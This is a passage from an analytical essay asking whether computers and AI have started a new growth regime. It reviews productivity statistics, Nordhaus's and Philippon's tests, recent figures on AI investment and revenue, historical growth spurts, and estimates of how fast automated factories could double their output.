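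Growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh (2008) used growth accounting to trace the sources of the increase. This method credits each input with its growth rate multiplied by its share of income and assigns the rest to TFP. Information technology (IT) enters the calculation twice, when other industries give their workers more of it and when the industry that makes it becomes more productive.

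| Period | Growth of output per hour (percent a year) | From more IT per hour worked | From productivity in making IT | IT's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1973 | 2.82 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 11 percent |
| 1973–1995 | 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 43 percent |
| 1995–2000 | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 59 percent |
| 2000–2006 | 2.50 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 38 percent |

Productivity growth rose by 1.2 percentage points in the late 1990s, and IT's contribution rose by 0.9. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve had already attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to IT in 2000. Computers did eventually raise measured productivity growth, and for a few years they accounted for more than half of it. But they only brought growth back to its rate before 1973. After 2000 their contribution fell by 40 percent, although total growth stayed high for several more years.

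The surge ended around 2004. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, about the same as when Solow made his remark. John Fernald (2014) found that the slowdown started before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that make IT or use it heavily, which suggests that an exceptional decade of gains from IT had ended.

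Robert Gordon drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He puts TFP growth at 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004, and 0.40 percent in the following decade. In his view, computers and the internet brought a one-time change in how offices and shops worked, which businesses had largely completed by about 2005. By his figures, the computer surge was shorter and weaker than the one that followed electricity and the internal combustion engine.

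### Whether the statistics miss the gains

Some technologists reply that growth never slowed and that statisticians fail to count what IT produces. Nordhaus quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued in 2015 that people underestimate Silicon Valley's contribution because "we don't have a good way to measure it". A smartphone replaces a camera, a map and a torch, and many of the services on it are free. National accounts value goods at their market prices, so a free map is valued at zero. Statisticians also understate real output whenever they miss an improvement in quality, because they treat the better product as if it were the older one.

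Nordhaus points out that this problem mostly concerns consumers. If free software helps an airline fill its planes, the airline's measured productivity rises, even if nobody puts a value on the software. In 2002, American businesses bought 77 percent of IT goods and services. Consumers bought the rest, worth about 2.5 percent of GDP. Suppose that statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus considers an upper bound. Growth for the whole economy would then be too low by 0.25 points a year. (His paper gives 0.025, apparently through a slip in the decimal point.)

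Nordhaus also estimates the value of free services from the time people spend on them. He assumes that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than the activity it replaced. These assumptions imply a value of about $400 billion a year, or 2.2 percent of GDP in 2015, which would add 0.11 points to annual growth if spread over the twenty years from 1995. His own totals, $135 billion and 0.04 points, are about a third as large and do not follow from his assumptions.

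Even with the arithmetic corrected, the two adjustments together come to less than 0.4 percentage points a year, while growth in output per hour fell by more than one point after the surge. If output per hour had grown by 2.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 instead of 1.5 percent, it would have been 15 percent higher at the end. Chad Syverson made a similar comparison in 2017 and found that estimates of the internet's benefits were far smaller than the missing output.

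Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse. Statisticians also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, and Nordhaus, following Gordon, thinks that the uncounted benefits of indoor plumbing, anaesthetics, electric light and antibiotics were far larger than those of IT. There is also no satisfactory way to add all such benefits to GDP. The full benefit of having water rather than none is the value of staying alive, so a total that included it would be infinite. Free digital goods probably make recent growth look somewhat slower than it was, but counting them would not make the years since 2004 a new regime.

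### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus also asked whether statistics other than growth could give an earlier warning of an economic singularity, which he defines as growth above 20 percent a year caused by rapid progress in IT. This could happen if consumers spend a growing share of their income on the goods whose productivity improves fastest, or if producers replace labour with information capital (computers, software and similar equipment).

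The answer depends in both cases on how easily information replaces other things. Let A be the quality of capital, K its quantity and L the number of workers. If e is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, then

capital's income / labour's income is proportional to (A·K / L)^((e − 1)/e)

If e is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it gets better and cheaper. Once that share is close to 100 percent, the economy behaves like the fully automated one described earlier, and growth accelerates for as long as A keeps improving. If e is below 1, capital's share falls and labour limits growth.

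The process is slow even when e is above 1. In Nordhaus's simulation, e is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital improves by 10 percent a year, yet growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. The exponent in the formula is then 0.2, so a sixfold rise in the ratio of capital's income to labour's requires a 7,776-fold increase in effective capital per worker. A rise of that size takes capital's share from 40 to 80 percent. Growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share reaches 80 percent.

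The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, some taken from Nordhaus's published 2021 version, and rates how strongly each points towards explosive growth. The last column of the table gives its ratings for July 2026 where it has a matching indicator. The wage figure in that column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's American data | His result | In 2026 |
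|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper fastest | Slight shift away from them, 1929–2012 | Negative | No matching indicator |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth averaged 1.3 percent a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | Strong evidence |
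| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at a rising rate | 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, then 0.5 percent | Negative | No matching indicator |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew 0.2 percent a year more slowly, 2000–2012 | Negative | Left out as ambiguous |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Software rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percent, 1990–2012, but computers fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
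| Wage growth rises | 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s, then 1.1 percent | Negative | Real hourly pay up 0.7 percent in a year |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. At Nordhaus's pace, the remaining 47.3 percent would rise to 80 percent in the mid-2090s, close to his original date.

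The Stanford lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation, and its two ratings of "strong evidence" are weaker than they sound. It compares recent data with a range of outcomes centred on each indicator's 2010 level, so a trend that merely continues can end up outside the range. The lab describes capital's share, and the share of software and research in the capital stock, as continuing their historical upward trends, and neither has clearly sped up. Output, TFP and labour productivity are growing at about their usual rates. Interest rates and electricity generation are slightly elevated, as one would expect early in a transformation, but this has many other possible causes.

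Capital's rising share also probably doesn't come from cheap computers. If e is below 1, as most of the estimates discussed earlier suggest, cheaper capital should have reduced that share. The rise could be due to automation of tasks that people used to do, or to higher profits. Profits per unit of output at American non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the latest four quarters. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may account for much of the earlier increase.

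Some of his negative results are also less informative than others. The Stanford lab leaves out the ratio of capital to output because highly productive machines would eventually lower it, the opposite of what Nordhaus expected. All the tests also take e as fixed, though economists estimated it from decades when computers could do only a small part of human work. If machines learn to do most of the rest, e could rise, and dates extrapolated from the old trend would be far too late. The tests are good evidence that the computers of 1950 to 2015 were not leading to a singularity, but much weaker evidence about technology with different abilities.

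### Productivity that grows in equal steps

Economists usually judge productivity against a constant percentage rate, and by that standard it has disappointed since the 1970s. Philippon argues that the standard is wrong. He compares two forecasts for productivity A after τ more years:

exponential: A·e^(g·τ)

additive: A + b·τ

He fitted an exponential model and an additive model to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast the years to 2019. The exponential forecast was much too high, and the additive one was close. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. At first that was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Forty years later productivity had doubled, so the same increase was growth of only 1.25 percent. On this account there was no American slowdown to explain, because equal increases are a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

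If growth comes in equal steps, a new regime should also make the steps bigger, which is simple to test. Philippon built a series for the world's leading economy back to the sixteenth century, using Britain until 1930 and the United States afterwards. He finds that the steps got bigger on three occasions. The growth rates in the table follow from his step sizes.

| Period | Yearly step (productivity in 1930 = 1) | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
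|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2 percent | 0.9 percent |

A formal test on American data from 1890 to 2019 finds only one break in productivity growth, in 1933, when factories and households were adopting electric power and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. It finds no break for computers because the surge after 1995 was too small and brief.

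It is less certain how large the historical breaks were than that none has occurred since 1930. The ninefold jump in 1930 coincides with Philippon's switch from British to American data. In American data alone, Jones and colleagues find that the step rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950 (with productivity in 1890 set to 1). For the early British figures, Philippon uses income per person as a stand-in for productivity, and he acknowledges that longer working hours may explain some of the increase after 1650.

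Other rich countries provide further evidence against a computer regime. In units of American productivity in 1947, the step grew from 0.023 in 1947–1990 to 0.027 in 1991–2019 in the United States, and from 0.022 to 0.028 in Sweden. Over the same years it fell from 0.037 to 0.016 in the euro area and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan, although firms there could buy the same computers as American firms. The end of postwar catch-up explains some of that decline, but Philippon thinks it doesn't explain all of it.

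Jones and his coauthors tested the additive model more formally. They gave the exponential model an initial probability of 90 percent, then updated that probability according to how well each model had forecast productivity ten years ahead. The additive model's probability hardly rose until the 1970s, because the break in the 1930s makes the two models hard to tell apart. It then rose to nearly 100 percent, apart from a short dip in the 2000s after the computer surge. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined, and in Korea and Taiwan during their years of very fast growth. The evidence for China is ambiguous.

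This is strong evidence against steady exponential growth in TFP, but Jones and colleagues say that a model with a milder upward curve could also fit. They interpret equal steps to mean that existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders new discoveries, or φ = 0 in the research equation from growth theory. But if official figures for the growth of research effort are right, equal steps require φ to be negative, meaning that discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates. Their data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the data cannot show whether AI has changed the size of the step.

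### The first years of generative AI

American productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s. Output per hour in business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are erratic, and the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent. Growth over the full year was 2.4 percent, revised up from the 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947.

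The recovery in American productivity has not yet reached manufacturing. Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the latest year and has grown by 0.3 percent a year since 2019, compared with 2.0 percent a year since 1987. Total manufacturing output has grown by 0.1 percent a year since 2019.

The timing of the recent productivity pickup also counts against AI as its main cause. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, but they expect large and lasting effects later. One Stanford AI expert cites the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as evidence that those effects have already started (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Five months later,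 however, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that labour productivity growth had not departed from recent levels.

Most of AI's visible economic effect so far comes from spending on data centres rather than from higher productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates the effect of this spending with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, annual spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumes 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American GDP, so he estimates that the construction boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent since mid-2024. Adding the effect of higher share prices on spending brings the total to 0.6 percent. He thinks AI is also starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs debatable.

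Other estimates are much higher, such as the one by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Such estimates depend heavily on how they treat imports, but imports cancel out in gross world product because one country's imports are another's exports. On Furman's figures, the extra spending is roughly $440 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of a world economy of some $120 trillion. That increase built up over more than two years and came partly at the expense of other investment.

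Another way to estimate AI's effect is to start from how people use it. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu's forecast and the much higher one by Aghion and Bunel come from the same formula, in which the productivity gain is essentially the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu used 4.6 percent of tasks over ten years and a saving of about 15 percent, which gives the 0.07 points a year mentioned earlier.

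Adoption may already have exceeded the first of those inputs. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the share of American work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025. The comparison is rough because hours that involve AI are not the same as tasks that AI makes cheaper. But a 15 percent saving on 5.7 percent of work would raise productivity by almost 0.9 percent, or about a third of a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared. A gain of that size would be worthwhile but nearly impossible to detect in the official statistics.

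### Delays between invention and productivity

People who expect more usually argue that businesses take decades to learn how to use a fundamental technology. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David answered Solow's puzzle by comparing the computer with the electric motor. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century, and they did not supply half until around 1920. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came after they gave every machine its own motor, which let them build cheaper single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This history fits Philippon's break around 1930.

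Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official statistics mismeasure productivity when firms adopt a new technology. Firms spend heavily on training, software and new ways of working, and the accounts mostly treat this spending as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity at first falls below its true level. Later, these unrecorded investments raise output, and measured productivity growth is too high. After correcting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, they found that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

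That correction is large, but it accumulated over decades, and it implies a higher level of productivity rather than accelerating growth. Electricity's break in productivity came about fifty years after the first power stations. On the same schedule, the break from computers should have come in the early 2020s, since Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. Growth has been faster since 2019, which a defender of the theory could cite. But an explanation that allows for any length of delay isn't evidence that the gains are coming. David's history shows that a large effect can follow a slow start, but many technologies that started slowly never had one.

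### How soon a new regime would be visible

Smaller changes in productivity growth take more years of data to detect. Since 1947, annual growth in American TFP has had a standard deviation of 1.22 percentage points, and Philippon finds almost no correlation between one year's growth and the next. The standard error of average growth over n years is therefore about 1.22/√n percentage points. A 2-point rise in annual growth would exceed twice the standard error after two years of data, a 1-point rise after six years, and a half-point rise after 24.

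If labour productivity growth is about as variable as TFP growth, its increase from 1.5 percent a year in 2007–2019 to 2.3 percent since then is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in six, and the pandemic has made growth since 2019 more erratic than usual.

Half a century of data is more than enough to judge the computers and networks that came before generative AI. They gave the United States about a decade of faster growth but did not start a new regime there or in the world as a whole. The four years of data since ChatGPT's release can rule out only large effects of AI that have already arrived. If the yearly increase in productivity had become three and a half times as large, as it did around the 1930s, total factor productivity growth would have risen from about 0.9 to about 3 percent a year, and the change would probably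 be visible by now. If annual growth had instead risen by half a percentage point starting in 2022, the change might not be distinguishable from noise until about 2046.

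## The fastest growth yet recorded in countries and industries

A few small countries have at least roughly doubled their output in a single year, and some industries have done so several years running. Growth in gross world product peaked at about 5 percent a year in the 1960s. The faster growth of these countries and industries is a guide to the world economy only if its causes could also operate worldwide.

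### Catching up, striking oil and recovering

The fastest growth that large economies have sustained for decades is about 10 percent a year. According to World Bank figures, South Korea averaged roughly that rate from 1963 to 1991, and China from 1978 to 2011. Both started far behind the richest countries, so they could copy machines and methods that others had already developed.

China also invested more than 40 percent of its output in its fastest years. The formula given earlier for a fully automated economy gives growth of 11 percent a year if 40 percent of output is invested, each dollar of capital produces $0.40 of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually. China was far from fully automated, but it had so many underemployed farm workers that new factories could keep hiring for decades. Growth slowed as that labour became scarcer and there was less technology left to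 copy.

Single years can be much faster.

| Country | Year | Annual growth | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | 1997 | 150 percent | New offshore oil |
| Macau | 2023 | 81 percent | Visitors returned after the pandemic |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1996 | 67 percent | New offshore oil |
| Guyana | 2022 | 63 percent | New offshore oil |
| Libya | 2017 | 33 percent | Oil output recovered after fighting |

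Two oil booms sustained average growth of more than 30 percent a year for at least five years. By the growth rates in Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025*, the country's GDP rose 40-fold between 1995 and 2008, an average of 33 percent a year. Guyana began producing oil in December 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Guyana's oil-driven economy has seen the world's fastest growth*. Annual rates published by the data service Knoema imply that its GDP then grew 5.4-fold in five years, an average of 40 percent a year. Rosales and Suarez (2023), in *The world's fastest growing economy*, forecast growth of 27 percent in 2023 and 34 percent in 2024, but Knoema's figures for those years are 34 and 43 percent.

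Both averages are above the 30 percent that defines explosive growth for the world. But each country had fewer than a million people when its boom began, so one offshore field could be larger than the rest of the economy. Foreign companies supplied the capital, engineers and production vessels, and other countries bought the oil. The world as a whole can't import equipment or export what it produces. The growth also depended on adding new wells. As Equatorial Guinea's fields declined, its output fell in eight of the eleven years after 2012, by 37 percent in total.

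Recoveries can be just as fast, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly an economy can build something new. In World Bank data, Libya lost half or more of its output in the civil war of 2011. It regained most of that in 2012, when growth was near or above 100 percent, depending on the edition of the data, but the economy was still smaller than before the war. The rise of a third in 2017 was also a recovery. By the rates in *Developing economies*, a table of annual growth by country, Libyan output in 2022 was still about 5 percent below its 2014 level. Macau's growth of 81 percent, from the CIA's *Country Comparisons*, followed a collapse in tourism during the pandemic. In all these cases most of the wells, hotels and skilled workers were already there, and the growth rate mainly reflects how far output had fallen.

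### American war production

Physical production has grown fastest under wartime mobilization. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 16 times as many in 1944. The table gives rounded figures for the number of aircraft and the total weight that new merchant ships could carry.

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | Growth of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
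| 1941 | 19,000 | 1.1 | 18 percent |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 8.1 | 19 percent |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 19.2 | 17 percent |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 16.3 | 8 percent |

Aircraft production more than tripled in 1941 and grew by about 150 percent in 1942. Shipbuilding grew about sevenfold in 1942 and more than doubled in 1943. Shipyards welded together large prefabricated sections, which cut the time to build a Liberty ship, the standard cargo vessel, from about eight months to about six weeks.

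These products were large, complicated and made of ordinary metal, so the war years are good evidence that heavy industry can more than double its output in a year. But total American output grew by only about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944. Much of the increase in ships and aircraft came from redirecting resources. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned their plants over to war work, and the unemployed, along with millions of women, took factory jobs. An economy can make such a switch only once, and by 1944 few workers were left to hire. The number of aircraft built grew by 12 percent that year, though this understates the increase in output because factories had moved towards heavy bombers.

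### Solar panels

Solar power is a better test of lasting growth because it has expanded for decades in peacetime. The world had a little over 1 gigawatt (GW) of solar capacity in 2000. By the end of 2025 it had about 2,974 GW, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). Capacity therefore grew about 37 percent a year for 25 years, doubling about every 2.2 years. Few important physical products have grown that fast for so long.

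Even so, installations have not doubled every year, and their growth has slowed sharply. TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS* gives these figures from the International Energy Agency's solar programme.

| Year | New capacity | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 465 GW | 93 percent |
| 2024 | 602 GW | 28 percent |
| 2025 | 698 GW | 16 percent |

The IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) gives a total of 698 GW of solar installations for 2025, counting 608 GW as firm and 90 GW as possible installations identified by experts. The industry association SolarPower Europe gives a lower total of 664 GW and expects installations to fall temporarily in 2026, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW in 2025*.

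pv magazine attributes the solar industry's new problems to the power system around it, and the slowdown isn't due to any difficulty in making panels. Where solar supplies a large share of electricity, grid operators have to switch panels off at sunny times, and further growth depends on storage, transmission lines and new market rules. These develop much more slowly than panel factories can expand.

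### AI computing and AI revenue

AI computing capacity now shows signs of explosive growth. In 2021, Davidson listed the absence of such signs anywhere in the economy as one objection to expecting explosive growth. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the total tripled that year. A more recent estimate, in its *Data Insights* for November 2026, is that capacity grew by 160 percent in a year, to 2.6 times its earlier level.

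The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Data-centre revenue at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also more than doubled two years running, from $15.0 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $47.5 billion in 2024 and $115.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

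Growth in computing capacity overstates growth in physical production, because each generation of chips does more than the last. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65 percent, while their total computing power doubled. The measure also uses chips' specifications on paper and includes chips that are not yet running, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Electric power is closer to a physical measure. The data-centre capacity available to OpenAI roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. But OpenAI rents this capacity, and some of the growth came from taking a larger share of the world's supply.

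The revenue of leading AI companies has grown faster still. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The exact increase was 1,127 percent (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion that quarter, about 2.6 times the level a year earlier (凤凰网, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026). The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

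Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. If the third-quarter rate continued for a year, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but higher usage added many times that amount.

Together the two companies were earning revenue at an annual rate of $108 billion, or about 0.09 percent of world output. Their contribution to GDP is smaller, because GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion on computing and infrastructure, and that money is already part of other companies' sales.

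### A fast sector inside a slow economy

Suppose that a sector with 1 percent of the world's output doubles every year while everything else grows by 3 percent. If prices stay the same, total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share of output:

total growth = share × 100 percent + (1 − share) × 3 percent

| Years from start | Sector's share of output | Total growth over the next year |
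|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| 2 | 4 percent | 7 percent |
| 4 | 13 percent | 15 percent |
| 6 | 35 percent | 37 percent |
| 8 | 67 percent | 68 percent |
| 10 | 89 percent | 89 percent |

For the first two years, the effect would be hard to notice in world statistics. By the sixth year, the world economy would have passed the threshold for explosive growth. A new growth mode takes over in the same way in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

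As Hanson observes, though, the size of the whole economy nearly always slows a fast-growing sector first. One limit is the supplies the sector has to buy from other sectors. If it spends 50 cents on them for each dollar of value it adds, these purchases take 27 percent of the other sectors' output after six years and would take an impossible 102 percent after eight. Long before then, the sector would have to slow down, use fewer outside supplies or start making them itself.

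The other limit is demand. The table above assumes constant prices, but when one product becomes far more plentiful than everything else, its price normally falls. The formula given earlier for capital's and labour's incomes also applies here, with e now measuring how easily the sector's product replaces everything else, and q the ratio of the two quantities:

spending on the sector / spending on the rest is proportional to q^((e − 1)/e)

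The next table keeps the sector's output doubling every year and changes only e.

| e | Yearly change in the sector's relative price | Share of spending after six years | Total growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 35 percent | 37 percent |
| 2 | −28 percent | 6.9 percent | 8.7 percent |
| 1 | −49 percent | 1 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 0.5 | −73 percent | 0.02 percent | 3.0 percent |

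With e = 1, the price falls just fast enough to cancel the growth in quantity, so the sector never exceeds 1 percent of spending, however long its output keeps doubling. With e below 1, its share shrinks towards zero. Physical output doubles every year in every row, so an economy could produce enormous quantities of a cheap good while GDP growth stayed near 3 percent.

Computers' falling share of American business income fits the lower rows, while spending on AI has so far matched the upper rows more closely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of AI-generated text at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Customers bought so much more that total spending rose steeply. Spending can easily rise this way while a product is new and most potential users have barely started buying it, so the increase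 doesn't show that spending will keep rising once AI is a large part of the economy.

AI companies are now approaching the point where the size of the economy limits their growth. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If all AI investment grew at that pace and the world economy grew at 3 percent, AI investment would reach a quarter of world output in a little over six years, about the share that the world now invests in everything. Epoch AI concludes that computing cannot keep growing at its present rate unless AI greatly accelerates the wider economy. If spending stayed flat, more efficient chips would still allow computing to grow, but more slowly.

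The economy may have been too small for any sector to escape these limits so far. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until an economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, in which case earlier failures are weak evidence about the next attempt. But the recorded cases include no successes either. Guyana imported its production vessels, American aircraft plants drew workers and metal from civilian industry, and AI companies buy chips, buildings and electricity from industries that grow far more slowly than they do. To keep doubling every year at the scale of the world economy, a sector would have to produce nearly all of its own inputs and increase their production at the same rate.

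## Input-output accounts: how fast automated industry could copy itself with present methods

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson writes that factories usually reproduce their own value in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of human workers grows far more slowly. He thinks the supply of workers limits growth because extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so economies today grow mainly through innovation. If machines could replace almost all factory workers, output would follow the equation Y = A·K given earlier, and Hanson considers it plausible that the economy would double every month or so.

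Hanson proposes this factory loop as the cause of the next growth mode. People can imagine thousands of feedback loops, such as dense cities that produce more inventions, some of which make cities denser. By Hanson's count, growth has jumped only about five times, so being able to imagine a loop is weak evidence that it will cause the next jump. He gives the factory loop more weight because standard growth theory already implies it. If runaway growth in machine intelligence requires machines as capable as people, the factory loop would also come first, because such machines could already work in factories.

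Hanson gives no source for the doubling time of weeks to months, and it depends heavily on which equipment one counts. Suppose a factory owns $100 million of equipment and ships $600 million of goods a year. Every two months, it produces goods worth as much as its equipment. But if it spends $500 million a year on steel, parts and electricity, other industries produced most of that value with their own equipment. A realistic doubling time has to include the equipment of every supplier, and of the suppliers' suppliers.

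### Two rough estimates of about a year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages through which physical production might accelerate:

- AI systems direct human workers, monitoring them through cameras and microphones and giving each one advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output would rise about tenfold, once, through better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs.
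- Robots replace human workers, including in the factories that make robots. No single robot copies itself, but the factories together can make every part of one another.
- Nanotechnology takes over, with very small machines building a wide range of structures.

The estimate for the robot stage is how long the number of robots would take to double with present physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

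One of Davidson and Hadshar's two methods compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it takes about two years to produce output worth as much as that capital. Reinvesting the output continuously would cut the doubling time to about 1.4 years, ignoring wear. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of production, and robots would have to replace it. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could speed things up by a factor of two to four. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

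Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Five months is too short an estimate of the doubling time, because today's price depends on the maker spreading the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would have to recover that cost in about one year. Building the factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and free cognitive labour shortens it again to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this estimate than on the one based on manufacturing.

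They also estimate how growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If the cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many robots, and the growth rate doubles. In studies of past industries, output had to double 1 to 10 times to halve the cost of chemicals, 1 to 2.5 times for computer hardware and 2 to 10 times for energy. For the whole economy, it takes about 3 doublings. They expect robots to take between 1 and 5.

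This is hyperbolic growth again. If cost halves every n doublings, the scale effect B is 1/n. The table starts from a doubling time of one year and uses the formulas at the beginning.

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Scale effect B | Years until output doubles monthly | Growth in output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 12-fold |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 1,700-fold |
| 5 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 250,000-fold |

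With slow learning, the economy would become enormous before it could double in a month, so shortages of energy and materials could come first. The learning curves are also uncertain evidence that producing more causes costs to fall. If an industry's output grows steadily, a cost that falls because of the passage of time will also appear to fall with output. Such a cost would not fall faster if factories multiplied faster.

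### Accounting for the whole supply chain

The most detailed calculation is in Part 1 of Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Its estimate of about a year is not independent of Davidson and Hadshar's, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method based on manufacturing capital. Binder, a physicist by training, works at Coefficient Giving, which published Roodman's and Davidson's reports under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Part 1 grew out of a project started by Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes.

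Binder starts from input-output tables, which record how much of each industry's product every other industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, Leontief used them in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. He was projecting for an economy much like the one in his tables, whereas Binder applies the method to an economy with a very different mix of industries and no workers.

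Suppose an economy has only two industries, one that makes machines and one that makes steel. For each dollar of yearly output, each industry needs the following.

| | Machine industry | Steel industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines installed | $0.50 | $1.50 |

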